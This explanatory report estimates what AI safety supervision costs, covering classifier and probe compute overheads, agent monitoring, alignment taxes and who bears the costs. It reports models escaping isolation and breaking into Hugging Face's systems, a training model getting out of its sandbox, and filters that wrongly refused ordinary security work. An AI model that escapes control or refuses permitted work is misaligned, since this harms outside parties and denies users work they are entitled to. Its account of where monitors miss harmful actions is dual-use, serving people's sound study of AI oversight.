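# What AI safety supervision costs compared with restricting deployment, and who pays

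## What is supervised AI, and what is it compared with?

The developers of the most capable AI models sell access to systems that can do harm as well as useful work. A model that finds flaws in software for the people who maintain it will also find them for a thief. A developer can supervise the model, which means doing things to keep it behaving safely while it is in use: alignment training (training that shapes how the model responds to requests), monitoring, filtering and human review. The developer can also restrict deployment by limiting who may use the model, for what, or from when. Both have costs compared with an unrestricted baseline, in which the developer sells the same model to anyone and supervises nothing.

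### Training, serving and computing

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters. To train the model, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve. Serving, also called inference, means running the trained model to answer a request. Training a given model is largely a one-off expense, while the expense of serving recurs with every request. Both consist almost entirely of arithmetic on specialised chips, so both require spending on chips, data centres and power.

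Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed its computing costs when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, reported that computing was the company's biggest expense, at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. That was 55 percent of revenue, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that $2.38 billion went to serving customers and estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

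Much supervision means running one AI model to check another, which uses the same chips that serve customers. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it had, and in such a shortage a chip used for checking cannot also serve a customer. The cost of the check is then its opportunity cost, the value of the chip's best other use. In Anthropic's half-year, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue on average, though an additional dollar might have brought in less.

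### One request under three policies

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a case in which a security worker asks a model to write a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known software flaw, to check that a repair has closed it. Defenders do this routinely, but an attacker could send an identical request.

Under the unrestricted baseline, the model writes the demonstration for anyone who asks. The closest equivalent on the market is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

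Under supervision, the request is subject to a filter, the model's own training, or both. In OpenAI's example, which used the standard version of GPT-5.5, either a filter flagged the conversation as a possible security risk and pointed the user to a vetting programme, or the model declined to write the attack and offered defensive help instead, such as a scan for affected versions. Anthropic took a milder approach with Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. Its classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse, pass a flagged security request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified of the switch. Anthropic reported from early data that fewer than 5 percent of sessions across all users involved a switch, though people who work in security presumably encounter it far more often.

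*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares the trade-offs of several tools for this kind of checking. A general language model instructed to look for harmful content is easy to set up, but every extra input adds computing and waiting time. A classifier trained for the purpose is usually cheaper and faster to run but takes longer to build. A probe, which is a small statistical test on the model's internal activity, adds almost no delay but generally needs retraining for each new model. Human reviewers judge ambiguous cases better but are slow. Whatever the tool, a developer that sets it to catch more harmful requests will also block more harmless ones, so these wrongful refusals are a normal consequence of supervision.

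Under restricted deployment, the answer depends on who is asking. In OpenAI's example, a defender who had passed identity checks got the demonstration. When the defender then asked to have it run against a live system, the version for vetted defenders declined. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with a smaller group under stronger verification, carried it out. In a later test, reported in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI's standard model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of a set of advanced security requests, or 2.0 percent with the basic tier of vetted access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, open only to the higher tier, completed 95.0 percent. OpenAI wrote the test itself, drew it from the riskier end of security work, and counted answers given rather than attacks prevented, so the figures show how much access differs between tiers but don't measure how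 much the restriction improves safety.

A restriction aimed at some users can also shut out everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less filtered counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. This is one reason identity checks matter so much to the cost of restriction.

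Most developers combine supervision with restricted deployment. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic sells the heavily filtered form to the public and the freer form to vetted organisations. It did the same with the 5.1 versions in September (Anthropic, 2026). At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's access rules limited GPT-6 Cyber to separately approved organisations, and a purchase alone did not guarantee access. Vetted users are still supervised. OpenAI officials told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber's users would face tighter account security and additional monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

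### Misuse and misbehaviour

In the test case, the danger comes from the person asking. This is misuse, which differs from misbehaviour, where the model itself does harm that nobody requested. (Researchers usually call the underlying fault misalignment.) OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* covers both. It warns of malicious people who use AI to steal credentials and exploit software flaws. It also describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's own models got round the controls meant to isolate them during an internal security test. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

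A developer's choice of policy should depend partly on whether it fears misuse or misbehaviour more. Vetting customers helps against misuse by keeping out some of the people who would do harm. It does little about a model that oversteps its instructions while working for an honest user, and it would not have helped at Hugging Face, where no customer was involved. Supervision can address both problems if it covers the developer's own use of its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same detection methods can work against both dangers. When a developer runs one monitor for both purposes, any division of its cost between misuse and misbehaviour is partly arbitrary.

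### The alignment tax

*Alignment Tax*, an entry by markovial on the AI researchers' site Alignment Forum, defines the term as what a developer must spend or give up to make a system aligned, beyond what an unaligned one would require. This includes developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. At one extreme, alignment requires nothing extra, so there is no reason to skip it. At the other, it destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

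The usual reference for the idea is a 2020 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who distinguished two responses to the tax. Companies and governments can be willing to pay it and hold a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align, until developers would pay the rest voluntarily. Regulation mostly falls under the first response and technical research under the second.

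Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike proposed to measure it in computing, which makes it easy to turn into money. If the unaligned model needs computing C to do a task at some standard, and the aligned model needs a larger amount C′ to reach the same standard, the tax is

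T = (C′ − C) / C.

An aligned model that catches up only by producing two answers and keeping the better one carries a tax of 100 percent. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the three extra answers add 30 percent overall. (Leike gives 40 percent for this case, which counts all four.)

A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers, human raters and computing. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used model with alignment training, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20 percent of what its predecessor GPT-3 had cost to develop. He added that most of this expense does not depend on the size of the model. It is therefore mostly a fixed cost, so the cost per sale falls as sales grow and is highest for small developers.

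A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, the process took about three because OpenAI could reuse its data and code. He expected this saving to be fragile because the techniques would become inadequate for more capable models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and widened its monitoring. Such a delay is a cost of supervision, but it also restricts deployment because customers get the models later, so an estimate that includes it under both headings counts it twice.

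Leike worried about the tax mainly because customers could move to a rival if an aligned model did worse at something they cared about. He thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where switching is easy. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He conceded that the products also differed in other ways.

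### The choice of baseline

Each of the three taxes is a difference from a baseline, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. The obvious choice is the raw model, after its first round of training but before it is taught to follow instructions. This choice is a problem because, on Leike's evidence, the performance tax measured against the raw model was negative. Alignment training made the product better and would have been worth doing even without safety concerns. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size. In human evaluations, people on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the raw model was given worked examples. Leike noted that the comparison left out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own.

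Comparing a supervised model with the raw, unrestricted model gives an upper limit on the cost of safety, because part of the spending counted goes to ordinary product quality. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on alignment training and monitoring, and a seller with no interest in safety would still have spent $70 million of it because businesses will not buy a model that ignores instructions or wanders off its task. Supervision then costs $100 million compared with the raw model, but $30 million compared with the product that seller would have shipped.

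Safety work is hard to separate from commercial work in recent products. Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that customers feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident when they used AI agents to test their own defences, and that OpenAI had worked on making GPT-6 Cyber respect instructions about what it may touch. That is safety work, but it is also a selling point. Fable 5's filters cover attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Anthropic says this is because such copies could spread without safeguards, but the filters also protect its business.

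Other measures have no such commercial use. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that it knew were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and made that margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The filter it added before restoring the model in July flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many security defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Customers do not pay extra for this additional blocking, and a seller who cared only about revenue would remove most of it, so it belongs in the cost of supervision on any sensible baseline.

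### Resource costs, transfers and who bears them

A resource cost uses up something society could have used elsewhere, such as the chip time needed to run a monitor or the afternoon a blocked user spends finding another way to do the job. A transfer only moves money from one party to another, as when a developer pays a fine to the treasury or a customer pays a seller a higher price.

Withholding a model can cause a real loss and also transfer money to rivals. Suppose a customer would pay $60 for work that is worth $100 to her and costs the developer $10 to serve. If the developer withholds the model and there is no substitute, the developer loses $50 and the customer loses $40 of consumer surplus, the value she would have received beyond the price. The whole $90 is a real loss. Now suppose a rival sells a slightly worse model, worth $95 to her, at the same price and serving cost. The first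 developer still loses $50, but the rival gains it, so the only real loss is the $5 difference in value to the customer. A developer's accurate estimate of what a restriction cost it can therefore far exceed the combined cost to everyone.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a criminal buys access to a model and uses it to rob a hospital, the sale harms the hospital, and a developer that considers only its own finances will spend too little on preventing such harm. Outsiders can also benefit. OpenAI says that GPT-6 found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, all since patched, which makes Firefox users safer without their having paid OpenAI for it. Refusing a legitimate defender can therefore harm outsiders too.

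The incidence of a cost is who ends up poorer because of it after prices adjust, regardless of who was billed. A developer that pays for monitoring may recover part of the cost by raising prices. The share it recovers, called pass-through, depends on how readily customers would leave. The rest reduces its owners' profits or what it pays its suppliers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of its monitoring, about 20 percent more computing during development, directly to customers. Customers can still be worse off if releases come later or the product does less. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Fable customers whose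 security questions were filtered to the weaker model therefore got lower quality at the same price.

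## How much extra computing does supervision need?

Developers usually state the extra computing that supervision needs as monitoring overhead, which is the computing used for checking as a share of the computing used for the work being checked. Most large systems check in stages. The first check uses little computing and covers all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second check that uses more, which may pass a smaller part on again. The overhead therefore depends on the share of traffic that reaches each stage and on how much computing the check there uses relative to serving that traffic.

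### The calculation

Let s be the share of traffic that reaches a stage and c the cost of that stage's check, as a fraction of the cost of serving the same traffic. For a system with n stages,

overhead = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ.

The extra computing that supervision needs equals the overhead times the computing spent on the monitored work. As a share of the developer's total computing, it equals the overhead times coverage, which is the share of total computing that the developer monitors.

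Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, including $3 billion on serving customers, and monitors only the serving, using three checks.

| Check | Share of traffic | Cost relative to serving that traffic | Added overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Review by a second model | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Full investigation | 0.1% | 2,000% | 2% |
| Total | | | 5% |

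Supervision adds 5 percent to the cost of the computing it checks, so the developer pays $150 million to check $3 billion of serving. That serving is 30 percent of the developer's total computing, so supervision costs 1.5 percent of the total. The full investigation covers 0.1 percent of the traffic but costs twice as much as the screen, which covers all of it.

The shares have to be measured in computing, not requests. If the conversations that the screen flags are three times as long as the average, 2 percent of conversations carry 6 percent of the computing, and the overhead rises from 5 to 9 percent. A developer that doubts its screen may also send a random sample of unflagged traffic to the second model. If it sends 5 percent of that traffic, the second model reviews 6.9 percent of all traffic instead of 2 percent, and the overhead rises from 5 to 9.9 percent, or $297 million, even if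 the extra reviews find nothing.

These sums value chips at what they cost. When chips are scarce, the opportunity cost is higher. At Anthropic's average revenue per dollar spent on serving its models, $150 million of computing could have brought in up to about $1 billion.

### Filters on chat traffic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, for its Constitutional Classifiers. These are language models that screen chats with Claude, chiefly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"). *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier read the user's request and another read Claude's answer.

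To estimate the cost, the researchers drew 1,000 exchanges at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and averaged the lengths of the requests and answers in tokens. They then worked out how many tokens each classifier would read and write. Writing a token costs more than reading one; for Fable 5, Anthropic charges five times as much. A Constitutional Classifier reads many tokens but writes at most one, while a checker that reasons in words before its verdict writes many.

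In a hypothetical exchange, the request has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 400. The main model uses 1 unit of computing per token read and 5 per token written, or 3,000 units in total. Two classifiers that use a quarter as much computing per token, and together read all 1,400 tokens, add 350 units, or about 12 percent of the main model's computing. If each classifier also writes 200 tokens of reasoning, the two add 850 units, or 28 percent.

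Anthropic estimated that the real classifiers required 23.7 percent more inference and raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models that surveys how developers screen their traffic. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Researchers at the company later wrote that the extra inference and refusals had limited how far it could deploy the system.

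*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that using a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to filter prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent to the cost. Much of that is duplicated work, since the filter and the main model each process the prompt from scratch. To reduce the cost, the paper tests two ways of reusing the main model's work. One is a linear probe. The other is a classifier that shares all the main model's layers except the last, which is retrained to recognise harmful prompts.

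The researchers trained the detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The classifier with one retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that adds about 25 percent to the computing needed. The better probes outperformed a separate classifier that adds 2 percent but did worse than one that adds 9 percent. The researchers assumed that the retrained layer adds 4.25 percent and that the probes needing the least computing add 0.1 percent. They called both figures illustrative because the true values depend on details of Claude's design, which Anthropic keeps confidential for commercial reasons. They tested only on attacks recorded against other systems, so the detectors might do worse against people targeting them.

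The same study costs a two-stage filter with a short version of the overhead formula,

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the cheap stage passes on. It leaves harmful prompts out because they are a negligible part of real traffic, so what a filter costs depends almost entirely on how often it suspects innocent users. If a probe costing 0.1 percent passes 5 percent of prompts to a checker as large as the main model, the total is 5.1 percent, against 100 percent for using the large checker on everything. In the study's tests, a cheap first stage cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy.

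Anthropic then tested designs of this kind on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The computing percentages in the table below are relative to the older pair of classifiers, not to the computing used to serve Claude.

| System | Computing, relative to the older pair | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair, one for requests and one for answers | 100% | 0.073% |
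| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier on everything, larger one on what it flags | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe on everything, classifier on what it flags | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The third system had a staged design, in which a small classifier read all traffic and about 10 percent went on to a larger one. The small classifier needed about a third as much computing as the larger one for the same traffic, which made it about 77 percent of the total (0.33 out of 0.33 + 0.10), so the researchers replaced it with a probe, which needs almost no extra computing. They calculated that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate checker needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

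Anthropic ran the fourth system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. *Exstill* cites an Anthropic estimate of roughly 1 percent computing overhead, measured on Claude Opus 4 traffic. Two rough calculations support this estimate. Taking 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent gives 0.8 percent. Sending 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier that uses a quarter as much computing as serving gives 1.4 percent. Both are inexact because the figures come from different generations of Claude.

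Refusals fell less than the published comparison suggests. The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues compares its refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent. The system that used the least computing also refused somewhat more than the two systems before it, so users bore part of the burden of the saving in computing. All of these rates are for a filter that covers a narrow subject. Fable 5's classifiers, which also cover computer security and have a deliberately wide margin, intervene far more often.

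Google uses a similar design. *Exstill* reports that Google DeepMind runs probes on its Gemini models to catch attempted cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the principle to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which used a quick test to discard most of the picture and slower tests for the ambiguous parts. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applied the same principle within a single probe on Gemma 3, adding more complex terms only when the simpler ones left the answer uncertain. This often matched the full probe's accuracy with a fraction of the computing.

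### Monitors on agents

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, over many steps. Monitoring one means checking what it does as well as what it writes. The only prominent estimate of the extra computing this needs is far above 1 percent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18 when the company announced its training pause, put monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". OpenAI said the overhead varied substantially across training and evaluation workloads, but gave neither a range nor its estimation method.

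At that point the monitoring covered all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From August 7 it also covered every use of the unreleased Astra model with tools. Reinforcement learning alternates between running the model to produce attempts and adjusting its parameters based on the results. The 20 percent applies only to inference, which here means producing the attempts. If that takes half of a training run's computing, monitoring adds 10 percent to the run's total computing.

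OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the system after a further expansion. Probes screen the model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can go through the monitored agent's whole history and run code to test what happened. On sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before the system alerts a person.

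Two features of this design increase the computing it needs. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that its probes do not flag, so the reviewer always checks at least 5 percent of the activity the probes screen. The most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes, which NDTV Profit attributes to the probes' sensitivity. The probes therefore save no computing on that work, and the reviewer checks all of it, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory.

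OpenAI's monitoring has expanded since August. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported at the end of October that OpenAI monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of Codex. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, reports that monitoring also covers most internal and external deployment settings. The 20 percent estimate predates both statements, so it may no longer describe OpenAI's current system. For Astra's outside customers, *Exstill* reports that, according to OpenAI, monitoring all use with tools requires significant computing, but it gives no percentage.

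### Why the figures differ

The published estimates all come from the developers themselves, and each describes a different kind of work.

| Estimate | Work checked | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, January 2025 | Chats on Claude.ai, from 1,000 sampled exchanges | 23.7% of serving |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | Prompts to Claude, with assumed costs | About 25% for a separate filter, 0.1% to 4.25% for reused computation |
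| Anthropic, cited in *Exstill*, 2026 | Claude Opus 4 traffic | Roughly 1% of computing |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Agents in training and evaluation, and Astra's use of tools | Roughly 20% of monitored inference |

The 23.7 percent and 20 percent figures are close by coincidence. Anthropic's first system ran every chat through classifiers that used fairly little compute. OpenAI's system starts with probes that use very little compute, and most of its overhead presumably comes from the later steps.

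Part of the gap comes from what each system checks for. Anthropic's classifiers look for one family of topics, and a few thousand words of chat are usually enough to decide. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of recent research, notes that both Anthropic's and Google's systems target misuse, not misaligned models. OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, any of which can occur in any task. Whether an action was authorised may depend on instructions from much earlier in the session, so the monitor has to read more and often has to reason about what it reads.

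According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report of October 31, OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on the smaller Terra and Luna models. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol's advantage came partly from tuning the monitor's instructions for Sol. Even so, a developer that cuts its overhead by choosing a smaller monitor will probably catch less, so two systems' overheads are comparable only if the systems catch about as much.

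Supervision can also require extra computing for the work being supervised. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and some models leave a clearer record than others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. A developer can sometimes get more readable reasoning by running a smaller model for longer, until it matches the ability of a larger one. OpenAI calls the extra computing a monitorability tax. It would not show up in an overhead figure like the 20 percent, because the model uses it to do the work itself.

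Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving traffic in the first half of 2026. If classifiers had covered all of that traffic, they would have cost about $24 million at the estimated overhead of 1 percent and about $564 million at the estimate of 23.7 percent. These figures only give a sense of scale, because Anthropic has not said how much of its traffic passes through the classifiers or what the rest of its monitoring costs.

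### What developers do not disclose

The largest gap is the share of its total computing that OpenAI monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted in August that the company had not disclosed it. Without that number, outsiders can't use the 20 percent figure to calculate how much computing monitoring takes overall. If OpenAI monitored 10 percent of its computing, monitoring would take 2 percent of the total, and if it monitored 50 percent, monitoring would take 10 percent. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. That suggests the amount is not trivial, but his remark doesn't quantify it.

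Developers may also check less traffic than their policies state. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unchecked between May and July. They tested the system before its expansion, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems. A developer with such gaps uses less computing for supervision than its policy implies, so an estimate based on the policy would overstate both the overhead and the protection.

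Developers rarely publish how much their monitors catch, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a low overhead reflects efficiency or neglect. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, examines monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the fact, and found published information only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, which is also needed to estimate the cost of monitoring.

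### Keeping expensive checks for risky actions

A developer that pays for safety checks is most at risk of losing customers if it pays for them on every action. Most of an AI system's actions could not cause a catastrophe even if they went wrong, so a developer could reserve its most expensive checks for the few that could. A check that uses 50 times as much computing as serving the model adds 10 percent to the computing needed for serving if it covers 0.2 percent of the work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a 2023 study by Greenblatt and colleagues that took a similar approach. It combined a weaker trusted model, a stronger untrusted model and human reviewers, which together did much better than any one of them could alone.

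OpenAI's alert figures give the argument some support. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier version of its monitor for internal coding agents checked tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, or at most one in 10,000, raised moderate alerts. Many of those were OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and no real session raised the most serious kind of alert. Even if investigating each alert had used 100 times as much computing as the session itself, it would have added no more than 1 percent to the computing the sessions used.

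But those alerts include only what the monitor flagged, and the saving depends on a small first check, or screen, that can find the risky actions. Suppose that 100 of every million actions are harmful. If the screen catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, a larger second check examines about 20,000 actions to find 90 harmful ones. The other 10 never reach the second check. To catch 99 of the 100, the developer has to make the screen flag more actions. If it then flags 20 percent of all actions, a second check that uses as much computing as serving the model adds 20 percent instead of 2, and one that uses 20 times as much adds 400 percent instead of 40.

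A first screen that uses little computing has to flag far more traffic than the system ends up blocking, even on a well-defined subject. In Anthropic's production system, the probe sent 5.5 percent of traffic to a second-stage classifier and the system refused 0.05 percent, so the classifier examined about 110 exchanges for each one blocked. This is practical because the classifier uses much less computing than the model it guards. If a check used 50 times as much computing as serving, examining 5.5 percent of traffic would add 275 percent to the computing needed for serving. Checks that need very large amounts of computing are practical only at the end of a longer series, and each earlier check can miss some of the harmful cases. If three successive checks each forward 90 percent of the harmful cases they receive, 73 percent reach the end.

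Deciding what to check is harder for misbehaviour by agents than for misuse. One of OpenAI's filters for biological weapons starts by checking whether a conversation concerns biology at all, but an agent that exceeds its instructions may be doing any kind of work. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its most advanced models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The Hugging Face incident began outside that group, in an internal security evaluation where, Diario TI reports, the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring.

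OpenAI takes the random 5 percent sample because it is still assessing whether its probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate what the probes miss, but it is slow when misses are rare. If one unflagged session in a million is harmful, OpenAI would have to sample about a million of them to expect to find one. At a 5 percent sampling rate, that would take about 20 million unflagged sessions.

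Detecting problems with little extra computing may also get harder as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports. CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's evaluations suggest that models are becoming more capable without writing out their reasoning. If monitoring that reasoning catches fewer problems, a developer has to examine a larger share of the work or run deeper checks to get the same protection, and both require more computing.

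Developers can avoid part of the detection problem by deciding in advance where risky actions may take place, much as a company gives a few employees access to its bank account and makes everyone else submit a request. If an AI agent can reach the internet or change important systems only through one narrow, heavily checked process, the developer knows which actions need the computing-intensive check without having to search for them. How much computing this saves depends on how well the rest of the system is sealed off. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, but in September a model in training found a way out, which the monitors caught within 15 minutes. In its November post, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models, and it also runs broad monitoring.

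## What does supervision cost besides computing?

Computing is the easiest part of supervision to price because it appears on a developer's own bills. Many of the other costs are never billed, and reach customers as worse answers, blocked work or a product that their compliance departments won't let them buy. An estimate of these costs has to start from something measurable, such as test scores, blocked requests or lost contracts, and then put a price on it.

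### Lost performance

Researchers measure what safety training does to a model's abilities by running the same tests before and after it. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on models that reason at length before they answer, gives an exact definition. If J₀ is the model's average score on reasoning tasks before safety training and J₁ the score afterwards, then

safety tax = J₀ − J₁ if the score fell, and 0 if it did not.

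This tax can never be negative, unlike Leike's performance tax, so it leaves out any improvement that the training brings.

The first measurements were reassuring. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell and colleagues, tested models with and without a prompt designed to make them helpful, honest and harmless. On coding tests, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced accuracy at every model size. The researchers concluded that the prompt may confuse small models but has little effect on large ones.

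A prompt is a mild intervention, however, and heavier training did more harm to models' abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Merging models worked best of the remedies the team tried.

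Reasoning models revived the worry that safety training makes models less capable. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues first trained a model to reason better, which also made it less safe. They then gave it safety training, which restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. Of the two sets of safety examples they used, the one that made the model safer also weakened its reasoning more. The 2021 result had suggested that the loss would fade as models grew, but this loss depends on the order of training, because safety training came last and disturbed what the model had just learned.

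Work in 2026 mostly tries to reduce the loss of reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts. One method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training adjusts the others. Another trains on shorter chains of reasoning and achieves a better tradeoff between safety and ability. *SAVeR²* teaches the model to reason about safety, picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and then trains the model with verifiable rewards. The 2025 survey concluded that earlier remedies reduced the loss but did not quite eliminate it. All of this work concerns safety training added to a finished reasoning model. A commercial developer may mix safety and reasoning training, so its loss could be smaller or larger.

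The easiest way to convert a drop in test scores into money is to count the extra attempts users need. Suppose safety training lowers a model's success rate on a task from 80 to 76 percent, and the user can tell at once when an attempt has failed. The average number of attempts per success rises from 1.25 to about 1.32, so the user pays about 5 percent more for the same work. The loss is larger if failures are hard to spot, because some go unnoticed.

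### Wrongful refusals

A developer can measure wrongful refusals by running harmless prompts that look dangerous and counting the blocks, or by having people review a sample of real blocks. The headline figure for Claude Fable 5, that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a switch to the weaker Opus 4.8, doesn't measure wrongful refusals because it includes justified switches along with mistaken ones. It is also an average over all users.

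According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, the filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. If work on those subjects made up a tenth of all sessions and produced nearly all the switches, up to half of the sessions on them would involve a switch. A biologist or a security engineer could then have a far worse product than the published average suggests.

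Accounts from security workers fit that picture, though they are anecdotes and don't show how often this happens. *AI Waves 13*, a newsletter, reported that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that Fable refused anything loosely connected to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that merely asking for secure code triggered the downgrade. The classifiers scan everything the model sees, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the filters too strictly and promised fewer false alarms.

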